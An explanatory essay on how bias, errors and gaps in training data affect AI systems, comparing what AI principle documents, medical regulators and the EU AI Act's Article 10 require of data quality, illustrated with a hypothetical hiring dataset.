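# Training AI on Biased, Inaccurate or Incomplete Data: What Principles Require and What the Evidence Shows

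## What it means for training data to be biased, inaccurate or incomplete

Most current AI systems learn their behaviour from examples, called training data, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Many published statements of AI principles, and now some laws, say that training data should be representative, accurate and complete, out of a reasonable worry that a system trained on bad examples will behave badly. Whether developers should therefore exclude biased, inaccurate or incomplete data altogether is harder to answer than it seems, partly because these three words cover at least half a dozen different faults. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) argues that the term "biased data" covers too many issues to help anyone find a remedy.

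The word "bias" has two meanings. In statistics, a biased sample is one that differs systematically from the population it came from, and the term carries no blame. In ordinary speech, bias means unfair treatment. Either can occur without the other. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) describes a case of unfair treatment based on a correct list of names. School boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020, and hiring delays left the classes at the end of the alphabet without teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, the great majority of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons.

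### How a system learns from examples

A hypothetical company wants to build software that ranks job applicants, using its file of past applications. This practice is common. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4 million applications that had all gone through a single vendor's algorithms.

Each line of the file describes one applicant's schooling, previous jobs and résumé wording. It also records an answer, called the label, such as the rating a supervisor gave the person after a year in the job. The software starts as a formula with many adjustable numbers. It computes a rating for each person, and the training procedure compares that rating with the label, then shifts the numbers slightly in whatever direction reduces the average mismatch. After many rounds, the formula reproduces most of the labels. Developers then try it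 on test data, which are applications they had held back, to see whether it also works for people outside the training file.

The training procedure measures correctness only against the labels. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) describes labels as supplying a "ground truth" that models learn to replicate. If the supervisor's rating was unfair, a model that reproduces it perfectly is unfair too. The procedure also reduces the average mismatch between predictions and labels, so a small group has little effect on the result. If 50 of 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, and the formula is wrong about half of them but right about everyone else, it is still 97.5% accurate overall.

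Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in much the same way but from a different kind of label. In pretraining, the first stage, they train on very large amounts of text, and the label for each stretch of text is the word or word fragment that comes next. This means people don't have to write the answers by hand, but the procedure also doesn't distinguish true sentences from false ones.

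### One hiring file, six kinds of flaw

Suppose the company's label is promotion to management within five years, and its promotion records contain no errors. If the company used to pass women over, the records will show that, and software that learns from them will tend to repeat the pattern or even enlarge it (amplification). This is historical bias, where the data record the world as it was, including its unfairness. Better measurement does not help, because the records are already accurate. Suresh and Guttag give the example of image searches for "CEO". In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, and whether the search results should show that proportion is a question about values that the data cannot settle. Deleting the gender column does not help much either, because first names reveal gender, and combinations of other details can too. Ceccon and colleagues call such features proxies,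 and regard deletion as ineffective because of them.

Now suppose the company promoted fairly but few women ever applied. The labels are sound, but the data have representation bias because they include too few women for the formula to learn which details of their careers predict success.

Label bias can arise when the company uses supervisors' ratings as its label for quality of work. Suppose 40 of 100 women did work that deserved a high rating, but supervisors gave one to only 30 of those 40. Ceccon and colleagues measure this with a flip factor, the share of a disadvantaged group's deserved positive labels that the data show as negative, which here is 10 out of 40, or 0.25. According to *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023), stereotypes about competence can bias supervisors' ratings of women and Black employees, and personal ties with managers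 can raise ratings, which disadvantages employees from groups with few managers. Even a correct label can be a poor measure of work quality. Some employers train software to predict how long a person will stay, but people who face harassment at work tend to leave sooner, so the software may give lower scores to the groups that face it.

Whether a bias is historical or in the label therefore depends on what the label is supposed to mean. A company's promotion records accurately show who rose, but they are a biased label when used to measure who had the ability to rise.

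Suresh and Guttag use two hypothetical engineers to show why the type of bias matters in practice. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles too often. Her data has representation bias, so adding pictures of women until the sexes are equal in number reduces the problem. Her colleague has a file of job candidates with human ratings, and his software rarely predicts that women will be suitable. He also adds more women to his data, but this doesn't help because the data has label bias, and the new candidates' ratings are skewed in the same way as the earlier ones.

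Plain errors include a mistyped date, a duplicate application, or a degree that résumé-reading software put in the wrong field. Such errors do less lasting harm when they are random than when they cluster. Suresh and Guttag note that, given enough data, a model trained on measurements with purely random noise will settle on the same values it would have reached with correct ones. Fabris and colleagues mention a clustered error, in which video interview software mismeasures the eye contact of candidates with impaired sight. Collecting more interviews would not average that error out.

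Records can also be missing. The company has ratings only for the people it hired, so it doesn't know how the rejected applicants would have done. Researchers call this problem selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives lending and bail as other examples. In bail, a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge released that defendant. Individual records can also be incomplete. Fabris and colleagues observe that occasional users of job platforms have less detailed profiles than frequent users and are ranked lower as a result.

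Finally, whole groups may be absent from the data. An advertising system may never have shown a job vacancy to older workers, or an inaccessible application form may have turned disabled people away before they applied. This is an extreme form of representation bias, and it is harder to notice because the data contain no record of the people who are missing. Giving extra weight to a group's examples cannot correct it, because there are no examples to weight.

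Real datasets usually have several of these flaws at once, and people disagree about which one to name. Amazon trained a recruiting algorithm on résumés from earlier years, most of them from men, and the algorithm penalised résumés with signs that the applicant was a woman, such as the captaincy of a women's football team. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) classes the dataset as incomplete because it had too few women's résumés, and suggests that synthetic examples might have helped. But the dataset was also an accurate record of a male-dominated industry. If Amazon's past preferences determined which résumés counted as successful, synthetic résumés that followed those preferences would have reproduced the problem.

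Accurate and complete data can still be biased, then. The faultless promotion file fits the EU AI Act's phrase "free of errors and complete". *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has one entry for bias from inaccurate or incomplete data and another for bias that remains when the data are accurate and complete. The two entries overlap, however, because the guidance puts unrepresentative samples under the second but lists diverse and representative data among the remedies for the first.

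### Two meanings of "representative"

A company that wants to repair its dataset has to decide what a representative one would look like. In a series of articles from 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller identified six uses of the term "representative sample". Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, consider two of these the most important for AI. One is a miniature of the population, with every group present in its true proportion. The other is coverage, which requires enough people from every group to learn about each, whatever their true share. Among 108 papers that introduced datasets at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, they found the coverage idea in 61% and the miniature idea in 14%.

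The two differ when one group is small. In a population split 95 to 5, a proportional sample of 1,000 people has 950 from the large group and 50 from the small one. Suppose the hiring software is wrong about 10% of people in each group, and the company wants to measure that rate from the sample. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true error rate and n is the number of people.

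| Sample of 1,000 | People from the small group | Standard error of that group's measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional (950 and 50) | 50 | 4.2 percentage points |
| Even split (500 and 500) | 500 | 1.3 percentage points |

With 50 people from the small group, the measured error rate could easily fall anywhere between about 2% and 18%, so the company could conclude that the software works very well for that group or very badly. With 500 people, the range narrows to between about 7% and 13%. However, the even split makes the estimate for the whole population less precise. Once the company weights the two groups back to 95% and 5%, the standard error of the overall error rate is about 1.3 points, compared with a little under 1 point for the proportional sample.

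When test data include too few members of a subgroup, a model's score and the stated confidence in that score may not hold for the subgroup (*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, 2026). Small numbers can be a problem in training too. Suresh and Guttag point out that even a sample that mirrors the population exactly can yield a less reliable model for a 5% minority. They call this representation bias, although the sample has no selection bias in the statistical sense.

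Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested the trade-off on census data from California. They trained simple models to predict income, some on a miniature of the state's population and others on a coverage sample, which deliberately favoured unusual combinations of characteristics. The models trained on the miniature were more accurate for other Californians, with a mean squared error of 0.79 against 0.83. Training on the coverage sample reduced a measure of unequal predictions between White and Native American residents from 0.24 to 0.16. It also gave lower error in 41 of the 50 places outside California (the other 49 states and Puerto Rico). These were linear models with nine inputs, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger systems, but its direction is what one would expect from the arithmetic. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also warn that coverage sampling will miss a marginalised group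 whose members look much like everyone else in the recorded data.

Coverage depends on absolute numbers. *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) gives the example of a medical dataset that needs at least 200 patients in each category of severity, so a category with 150 falls short, however large its share. Other fields define their terms differently. For aircraft, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) uses "representativeness" for whether each operating condition follows its prescribed distribution, and "completeness" for whether the data contain the necessary combinations of conditions. A requirement for representative data may therefore mean different things in different documents.

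A sample represents only the population it came from. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) argues that even perfect representativeness in one population gives no information about how a model will perform in another. Our company could balance its file for the head office and still have poor data for a new branch abroad.

### The error gap

The error gap is the difference between a system's error rates for two groups. If the hiring software misjudges 8% of men and 14% of women, the gap is 6 percentage points. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) expresses the gap as |γ₀ − γ₁|, where γ₀ and γ₁ are those two error rates.

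The size of the gap depends on which errors one counts. Suppose the software makes 10 mistakes about 100 men and 10 about 100 women, so the overall gap is zero. If its mistakes were to recommend 10 men who then did badly and to reject 10 women who would have done well, the women still have reason to object. Researchers therefore often compute separate gaps for false positives (here, wrongly favourable predictions) and false negatives (wrongly unfavourable ones).

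Chen and colleagues trace the gap to several sources. The training data may hold too few examples of one group, or the model may be too simple to fit both groups well. The recorded facts may also predict the outcome better for one group than for the other. In that case, more examples will not close the gap, and the company has to record something new about its applicants. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) holds that omitting a relevant variable cannot in general create a disparity by itself, only worsen an existing one. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' last point mostly in wording, because it concerns bias in the data and they are counting a model's errors.

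A small error gap is reassuring only if the labels are sound. Software that copied the supervisors' ratings exactly would make no errors when measured against those ratings, so its error gap would be zero, but the 10 women whose good work went unrecognised would still lose out. An error gap is therefore an incomplete measure of fairness because it doesn't capture historical bias in the labels, which Chen and colleagues say they leave out of their analysis.

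### Four answers to the main question

People who ask whether AI should learn from flawed data at all tend to give one of four answers. Many principle documents and data-protection authorities lean towards cleaning the data before training, by finding errors, filling gaps and balancing groups. Some developers would rather train on broad data, flaws included, because they think a system needs wide exposure to the world and that later training or adjustment can correct unwanted behaviour.

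Others argue that no data are clean, because every dataset reflects somebody's choices about what to record and why. They think the company should therefore first ask whether to build software that ranks applicants at all. The last answer is that it depends on what the data are for, and that flawed data are the right data to use when the aim is to describe or detect a flaw. A researcher who wants to measure past discrimination in the company's promotions, for example, needs the promotion file unaltered.

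## What AI principle documents say about data quality

The best-known count of what AI principle documents contain is *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), from Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center. Jessica Fjeld, Nele Achten and colleagues read 36 prominent documents from governments, international bodies, companies, professional associations and advocacy groups. They recorded which of 47 principles each document contained and grouped the principles into eight themes, such as privacy and accountability. They chose the documents for prominence and variety rather than at random, so their percentages may not hold for AI principles in general.

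All 36 documents addressed fairness. Non-discrimination and the prevention of bias appeared in 32 of them (89%), but representative and high-quality data appeared in only 13 (36%). At least 19 documents therefore called for AI that does not discriminate but did not call for good data. Fjeld and colleagues treat good data as one way to prevent discrimination. By good data they mean inputs that suit the system's task and accurately reflect the population it will deal with. They add that even a representative dataset can carry historical bias.

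*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), a larger review published three years later, coded 200 guidelines and found fairness or non-discrimination in about three-quarters of them. It did not include data quality among the 17 principles it counted, so it cannot show whether requests for good data have become more common since the Harvard study.

Counts like these also give a passing mention the same weight as a firm duty, even though the wording determines what a developer would have to do.

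### Seven documents compared

The earliest of the seven documents compared here is the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from The Public Voice, a coalition of civil society groups. An expert group wrote the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) and received more than 500 comments on its first draft. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, set out its principles in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and last revised them in May 2024. By the OECD's count, they now have 47 adherents.

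UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The G7 group of large economies followed in October 2023 with the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. By March 2026 the wider Hiroshima process had 66 countries and 38 partner organisations, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP).

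The last two documents cover particular fields. INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation* (2024) is for police agencies (UNICRI is the UN's research institute on crime and justice). In medicine, the American, Canadian and British regulators published ten principles in 2021 as *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), to which all three belong, issued its own *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* in 2025. *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025) describes the two sets of principles as practically identical.

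None of the seven is legally binding.

| Document | Who should act | Data flaws it names | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Public Voice, 2018 | Institutions that develop or deploy AI | Poor quality, irrelevance, unknown origin | Establish where data came from; assure quality and relevance |
| European Commission expert group, 2019 | Anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI | Social bias, errors, incompleteness, malicious data | Address flaws before training; test and document datasets |
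| OECD, revised 2024 | AI developers and operators; governments | Harmful bias; unrepresentative data (in the advice to governments) | Developers: trace datasets and manage risks. Governments: consider investing in representative open data |
| UNESCO, 2021 | Mainly governments | Prejudice, stereotypes, false information, lack of diversity | Ensure that datasets do not foster these; keep evaluating data quality |
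| G7, 2023 | Developers of the most advanced AI | Harmful bias | Manage data quality ("encouraged") |
| INTERPOL and UNICRI, 2024 | Police agencies | Discriminatory bias; unrepresentative, inaccurate or outdated data | Remove identifiable biases; disclose the limits of datasets |
| IMDRF, 2025 | Makers of medical devices | Unrepresentative patients, weak reference data | Use adequate samples; keep training and test data separate |

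### Who has to act

The OECD mentions representative data only once, in its advice that governments "should also consider" public investment in open datasets that are representative and respect privacy. Its five principles apply to "AI actors", its term for the people and organisations that build or run AI systems, and contain no request for representative, accurate or complete data. Under these principles, AI actors should keep their datasets traceable, so that others can analyse a system's outputs, and should manage risks such as harmful bias at each phase of the system's life. Where feasible and useful, they should also give people plain information about the sources of the data behind a decision.

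This leaves developers a good deal of freedom. The hypothetical company with too few women in its hiring file could manage the risk of harmful bias by collecting more data, adjusting its software after training, or dropping the project if the risk is too great. The OECD also advises governments to adopt "outcome-based approaches" to regulation, which allow different ways of reaching a goal.

UNESCO's demands on data are stronger, but they too fall mainly on governments. UNESCO asks member states to ensure that training datasets "do not foster" inequality, prejudice or the spread of false information, and to pay particular attention to regions where data are scarce. Member states should also promote diverse datasets that reflect their own populations. UNESCO's direct demands on AI actors concern results more than data. AI actors should make "all reasonable efforts" to avoid reinforcing or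 perpetuating biased applications and outcomes. Since member states apply the Recommendation voluntarily, the stronger demands apply to a company only if its government decides to impose them.

The G7 addresses developers, but only those working on the most advanced systems, and in mild terms. It "encourages" them to take appropriate measures to manage data quality to mitigate harmful biases. It is slightly firmer about record-keeping, saying that developers "should seek to enable traceability" of datasets. Because the sentence on data quality is aimed at harmful biases, it does not clearly cover an error such as a wrong boiling point in a chemistry text, which seems unlikely to cause one.

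Police agencies that buy AI systems instead of building them cannot repair the training data. INTERPOL and UNICRI still recommend that these agencies investigate the data's origin and contents, and that independent third parties test a system before an agency buys it. The EU expert group similarly recommends testing and documenting systems that an organisation acquired elsewhere.

### What counts as good data

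Few of the seven documents ask for data that are representative, accurate and complete. The EU expert group comes closest. It warns that data may contain "socially constructed biases, inaccuracies, errors and mistakes", names incompleteness as another source of unfair bias, and includes a question about representativeness in its checklist for developers. The Public Voice asks only for "quality and relevance", and reserves the word "accuracy" for a system's decisions. Its *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018) devotes a single sentence to the data duty, saying that it follows from the duty to make accurate, reliable and valid decisions. On that reading, data are good enough if the decisions based on them meet those standards.

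Documents that call for representative data usually don't specify whether they mean a miniature of the population or adequate coverage of every group. INTERPOL and UNICRI write that the training data for a face recognition system must "represent the population in which it will be deployed", which suggests a miniature. But they then describe a coverage problem, where the data have too few faces from an ethnic minority for the system to learn the finer differences between them. Even a perfect miniature can include very few people from a small group, so an agency could meet the stated requirement and still have this problem. UNESCO's phrase, diversity and inclusiveness that "reflect" a country's population, could also have either meaning.

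Medical regulators' principles are more exact. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* asks that the relevant characteristics of the intended patients, such as age, sex and ethnicity, be sufficiently represented "in a sample of adequate size". This ties coverage to a particular group of patients and a particular use. The principle applies to test data as well as training data, so that results generalise to those patients and reveal where the device may do worse.

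The regulators' principles also cover labels more fully than most of the other documents do. A device that detects tumours is trained and tested on scans that someone has labelled as showing a tumour or not. The regulators want developers to use the best available methods to build such a reference dataset and to understand its limitations. If the original diagnoses were less reliable for some groups, the dataset would have label bias, which a requirement for representative data alone would not address.

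INTERPOL and UNICRI are unusually clear that good data alone do not make a system accurate. They explain that a face recognition system calculates the probability that two pictures show the same person and reports a match if the probability exceeds a threshold chosen by the developers. A higher threshold, such as 99%, gives fewer false matches but misses more true ones. If the training data included too few examples of some groups, false matches will be more common for those groups. Accuracy also depends on picture quality. Some systems are more than 99% accurate in ideal conditions but less than 80% accurate with side views or pictures from cheap webcams.

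### No document gives a threshold

None of the seven documents gives a number or a pass mark for data quality, which is reasonable because the right level depends on the use. Data4SDGs' *Embedding quality assurance in data collection and analysis* points out that healthcare and humanitarian relief need better data than many other uses, so no universal definition of "good enough" data is possible. A film recommendation system, for example, can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a device that sets insulin doses.

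But someone who knows what the data will be used for can turn a vague standard, such as "a sample of adequate size", into a precise threshold and defend it. Suppose the maker of a medical device expects it to give wrong results for 10% of patients in a small group, and wants to measure that rate with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The standard error formula given earlier can be rearranged as n = p(1 − p)/SE². With p = 0.10 and SE = 0.02, the maker needs 0.09/0.0004, or 225 patients from the group. A standard error of 1 point would require 900. These figures are for test data, and there is no such simple formula for the number needed for training.

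Medical regulators are adding this kind of detail. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from April, links the ten principles to each step in a device's life and includes an appendix of common evaluation metrics. RAPS's *IMDRF drafts framework on best practices for using AI in medical devices* quotes the draft as calling the principles "foundational best practices", with data quality first among the areas they emphasise. Adding such detail to the general documents is harder because they cover systems as different as tumour detectors and chatbots.

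Because there is no threshold, two companies can train similar hiring software, one on 50 women's files and the other on 5,000, and both can say they follow the same principle. An outsider has no basis for disputing either claim.

### Removing flaws, reducing them or recording them

None of the seven documents forbids training on flawed data outright. The strictest wording calls for removing bias. The EU expert group says developers should remove "identifiable and discriminatory bias" when they collect data, "where possible". INTERPOL and UNICRI use nearly the same phrase for police data but leave out "where possible". The word "identifiable" still limits the duty to biases that somebody has noticed.

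Removing bias from data may also be harder than it sounds. Suppose a police force sent most of its officers to one district for ten years and so recorded most of its drug arrests there. INTERPOL and UNICRI recognise that historical police data can reflect prejudice of this kind. If the force deletes the district's records, its data become incomplete instead of distorted. If it scales the figures down, it needs an estimate of how much drug crime went unrecorded elsewhere, which it cannot get from the arrest records. The force could more easily decide not to use arrests to predict crime, or to use them only to study its own past conduct.

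UNESCO's wording is more flexible on this point. It requires that datasets "do not foster" prejudice, and whether a dataset does so depends on how it is used. A collection of racist messages may well foster prejudice in a chatbot that learns to imitate them, but it can reduce prejudice when used to train a filter to recognise such messages. Read this way, UNESCO's rule would allow developers to use very biased data for purposes such as filtering. UNESCO also makes a more ambitious proposal, that governments invest in diverse "gold standard" datasets, but only "if possible and feasible".

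All seven documents ask for some record of the data. The Public Voice wants institutions to establish where data came from, the OECD and the G7 want datasets to be traceable, and the medical regulators want users to know the characteristics of the training and test data. UNESCO encourages standards for annotating datasets, so that people can easily see how the data were gathered and what properties they have. INTERPOL and UNICRI ask for disclosure of a dataset's limitations, including whether it is accurate, up to date and representative. This request implies that police may use data with limitations.

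Recording a dataset's flaws lets later users avoid it for tasks the flaws would spoil and choose it for tasks where they do no harm, though it doesn't correct them. For software that answers emergency calls, INTERPOL and UNICRI want the training data to include the accents, dialects and languages of the area. They also accept that some callers will still be hard to understand because of noise, panic or an unfamiliar dialect, so the system must quickly transfer those calls to a human operator. The transfer protects people whom the data missed, even if the agency doesn't know in advance who they are.

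The requirement for good data can also conflict with other aims in the same document. INTERPOL and UNICRI recommend that systems collect as little data as possible and store it as briefly as possible to protect the environment, but they also want "sufficient and good quality" training data for accuracy. They acknowledge that their principles will sometimes conflict or be impossible to fulfil entirely, and advise agencies to rely on other principles in such cases. The conflict may be sharpest for small minorities, because a police force can only represent them well in training data by collecting more data about them.

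### The objection that no dataset is unbiased

Many of the documents that Fjeld and colleagues counted trace discrimination to biased data, which suggests using unbiased datasets as the remedy. Fjeld and colleagues object that this assumes unbiased datasets exist. They also see in it a hint of "technochauvinism", the belief that technology can solve what are really problems of people and institutions.

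Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use to train language models, is an example of a dataset that seems hard to make neutral for every purpose. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) found that it is neither the entire web nor a representative sample of it, because an almost fully automated process gives priority to pages on some domains over others. Common Crawl also deliberately leaves in hate speech so that researchers can study it, although the Mozilla Foundation regards such text as undesirable for training language models. Removing it would also be a choice, and would make the archive less useful to those researchers.

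The Public Voice's memorandum states that all automated systems make decisions that reflect bias and discrimination, and it requires only that those decisions not be unfair. According to the memorandum, there is "no simple answer" to what is unfair, and the evaluation often depends on context.

Defenders of the principle have two replies. First, hardly any of the seven documents literally demand unbiased data. They refer to mitigating, managing and minimising bias, which a developer can do without being able to eliminate it. Second, some datasets are better than others even if none is perfect. Going from 50 women's files to 500 is an improvement even if the larger dataset is not neutral either.

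These replies are convincing for representation bias and plain errors, where people usually agree on which changes would improve the data. They are less convincing for historical bias, because the records are already correct and people may disagree about what a better dataset would contain.

Some of the documents deal with that problem outside their lines on data quality, by addressing whether to build the system at all. UNESCO wants public authorities to assess whether adopting AI is appropriate before they consider which method to use. The Public Voice's memorandum describes answering the same question as a central purpose of assessment, and recommends that a project not go forward if the assessment reveals substantial risks. The objection therefore seems right about a rule such as "use only unbiased data", which nobody could follow, but it does not undermine a duty to look for bias, reduce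 it where people agree on what would be better, and reconsider the project where they do not.

### The dispute over who decides what is accurate

People disagree about accuracy as well as fairness. In June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, objected to Grok's answer to a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this "objectively false" and said that Grok was repeating the views of established news media. A few days later he announced on X that xAI would use a new version of Grok to rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, "adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain the model on the result. He complained of "far too much garbage" in models trained on uncorrected data.

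Taken at face value, Musk's plan is to make training data complete and accurate. This is close to the EU expert group's recommendation that developers deal with inaccuracies and errors before training. Yet the plan alarmed many people who support that recommendation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, compared it to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which officials rewrite old newspapers to suit the government. The disagreement was over who would decide what counted as an error, which the principle that data should be accurate doesn't specify.

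The plan also had a technical weakness, because Grok learned from the same kind of text that Musk wanted it to correct. Grok would probably have learned any widespread mistake in that text, and would be likely to leave it in place or even add it to passages that were right. Instructions from xAI could change Grok's corrections on particular topics, but those corrections would then depend on the views of whoever wrote the instructions.

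Governments, like private companies, might misuse such a power. UNESCO asks governments to ensure that training data do not spread disinformation or disrupt freedom of expression or access to information. A government that wanted to suppress an inconvenient fact could use the part about disinformation as an excuse and ignore the protections for expression and access to information. The rules governments set on political neutrality for the AI they buy raise similar doubts.

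Supporters of accurate data can reply that most errors are not open to dispute. Anyone would agree that a duplicate job application, a date of birth in the year 2091 or a scan filed under the wrong patient is a mistake, and a developer can correct it by checking the original record. Disagreement about politics is not a good reason to leave such mistakes in a medical dataset. This reply is sound, but it covers fewer cases for language models, which learn from text on history, religion, economics and other subjects where informed people disagree.

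Another reply is that developers can't avoid making judgements about training data. If xAI had left its training text alone, Grok would have reflected whatever claims appeared most often in it, and how often a claim appears is a poor guide to whether it's true. Filters for spam or low-quality writing also require developers to judge which sources to keep. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks uncorrected data are neutral, but it's no reason to trust any particular person to correct them.

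The more useful safeguards govern how people make corrections. A developer can keep the original data, log each change with the reason for it, and let outsiders examine both. This would extend the traceability that the OECD and the G7 already ask for. For disputed claims, the developer can keep the competing accounts, labelled as such, instead of deleting all but one. The medical regulators take a similar approach to reference data. They call for using the best accepted methods and being clear about their limits, so other experts can criticise the method. If Musk had proposed to publish the rewritten text next to the original, historians and other specialists could at least have checked the changes in their own fields.

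## How laws and technical standards turn the principle into duties

The European Union's AI Act repeats much of the principle documents' language but makes it binding on providers of high-risk systems, which include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it to use under their own name. The hypothetical hiring company would therefore be a provider even if nobody else used its software.

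Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets out the duties on data. Paragraph 2 concerns how a provider handles its data, and paragraph 3 sets a standard for the data themselves. Neither applies yet. The EU postponed both in July 2026, and they will start to apply to hiring software in December 2027.

### What providers must do with their data

Paragraph 2 lists eight matters that a provider's practices must cover. The right-hand column gives examples of what each might mean for the hiring company.

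| Article 10(2) | What the hiring company might do |
|---|---|
| (a) Design choices | Explain why it trains on past applications and not on, say, work samples |
| (b) Origin of the data, and the original purpose of personal data | Record that applicants sent in their details to get a job, not to train software |
| (c) Preparation, such as labelling and cleaning | Describe how it turned résumés into data fields and who gave the ratings |
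| (d) Assumptions about what the data measure and represent | State that it treats a supervisor's rating as a measure of good work |
| (e) Availability, quantity and suitability | Judge whether 50 women's files are enough |
| (f) Examination for possible biases | Compare ratings and error rates between groups |
| (g) Measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases | Collect more files or choose a better label |
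| (h) Gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance | Note that it has no ratings for people it rejected, and plan for this |

Item (d) is the most useful against label bias. Once the company has written down that it treats supervisors' ratings as a measure of good work, a colleague or inspector can question that assumption.

Item (f) covers only biases that are likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, so a provider need not look for every statistical skew. It gives special weight to cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. In hiring, for example, the software's recommendations help decide who gets a job, and only people who are hired receive the ratings used to train the next version. If the first version wrongly rejects most applicants from one group, the second will have few ratings from that group to learn from.

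A provider that finds a bias must take "appropriate measures" against it, but none of the eight items requires the provider to discard the biased data. It can keep the data and correct for the bias.

### What the standard for the data concedes

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal would have required datasets to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, without qualification. Hardly any large dataset could have met that rule. The final version of paragraph 3 relaxes this rule. Judged against the system's intended purpose, data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", but they have to be complete and error-free only "to the best extent possible".

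"Sufficiently" means that a dataset need not match the population exactly, but paragraph 3 doesn't define how close it must be. It also leaves unclear whether "representative" means matching the population's proportions or having enough data on each group. Its next sentence suggests the second reading, because it requires appropriate statistical properties "as regards the persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A hiring dataset that accurately reflects a male-dominated trade could therefore fail this test if it includes too few women for the system to learn from.

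The phrase "to the best extent possible" allows for some remaining errors and gaps. As written, it qualifies only freedom from errors and completeness, so a provider can't use it to excuse data that are irrelevant or insufficiently representative. Summaries of the law often obscure this limit. For example, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) omits "sufficiently" and appears to apply "to the extent possible" to the whole list. What is possible also depends on current methods. As *Governance-as-Code* (2026) notes, Article 8 of the Act requires providers to comply in light of "the generally acknowledged state of the art", so an excuse that is acceptable in 2027 may not be in 2032.

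Because the duty depends on the system's intended purpose, data can be good enough for one job and not for another. The provider defines that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. It can legitimately lighten the duty by defining the purpose narrowly, though this also limits what it can advertise. Software offered only for warehouse jobs in Portugal, for example, needs data only about such jobs. Paragraph 4 also requires datasets to reflect the place and setting of use, as far as the purpose requires, so data from the head office might not be suitable for a branch abroad.

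The error-free promotion file, with its record of passing women over, could meet the data quality standard in paragraph 3. Paragraph 2 would still require the company to state what it assumes promotion measures and to examine the file for bias that could lead to discrimination. Historical bias therefore falls more under the duty to examine and mitigate than under the quality standard.

Checking compliance may be harder than stating the rule. For systems that use personal data, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* proposes using methods from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, such as encryption, access controls and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). Organisations already know how to apply and inspect these methods. But these measures protect the people in a dataset and don't affect whether it includes enough women.

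*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that Article 10 presumes a finite dataset that a provider can examine before anyone uses the system. AI agents carry out tasks in many steps and take in new data as they work. The Act requires continuous risk management, but its data duties mostly apply before use, which leaves a gap when the data keep changing. The criticism is weaker for software that ranks applicants with a fixed formula.

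### A hiring system built on another company's model

Suppose the hiring company stops training its own software and instead rents a general language model from a large developer. The model scores each résumé against the job description. The company has never seen the text the developer used to pretrain the model, and the developer treats much of the relevant information as a trade secret.

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked through a case like this with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They turned the Act's technical requirements into a checklist of 94 items with 488 questions. In their example, the company uses the model without further training, and recruiters make the final decision.

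The company has to decide which data Article 10 covers. Under paragraph 6, a system developed without "techniques involving the training of AI models" has to meet the data requirements only for its test data. Punzi and colleagues ask only about test data, which fits a company that trains nothing itself. But one could argue that the system depends on training, even though another company did it, and that paragraph 3 therefore covers the pretraining text. The company would then have to vouch for billions of words it cannot read. The narrower reading seems more workable, and *Governance-as-Code* partly supports it, arguing that the Act does not require downstream companies to document every sample in a web-scale text collection.

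On that reading, the company examines the model's behaviour instead of its training data. Punzi and colleagues ask whether the test sample is large enough to give reliable results for each group, and whether the company assumes that similar qualifications from different countries are equivalent. They also ask whether its idea of a "successful" past candidate reflects past underrepresentation of some groups. To gather evidence, the company could remove particular details from résumés and record how the scores change, or score simulated applicants with varied profiles.

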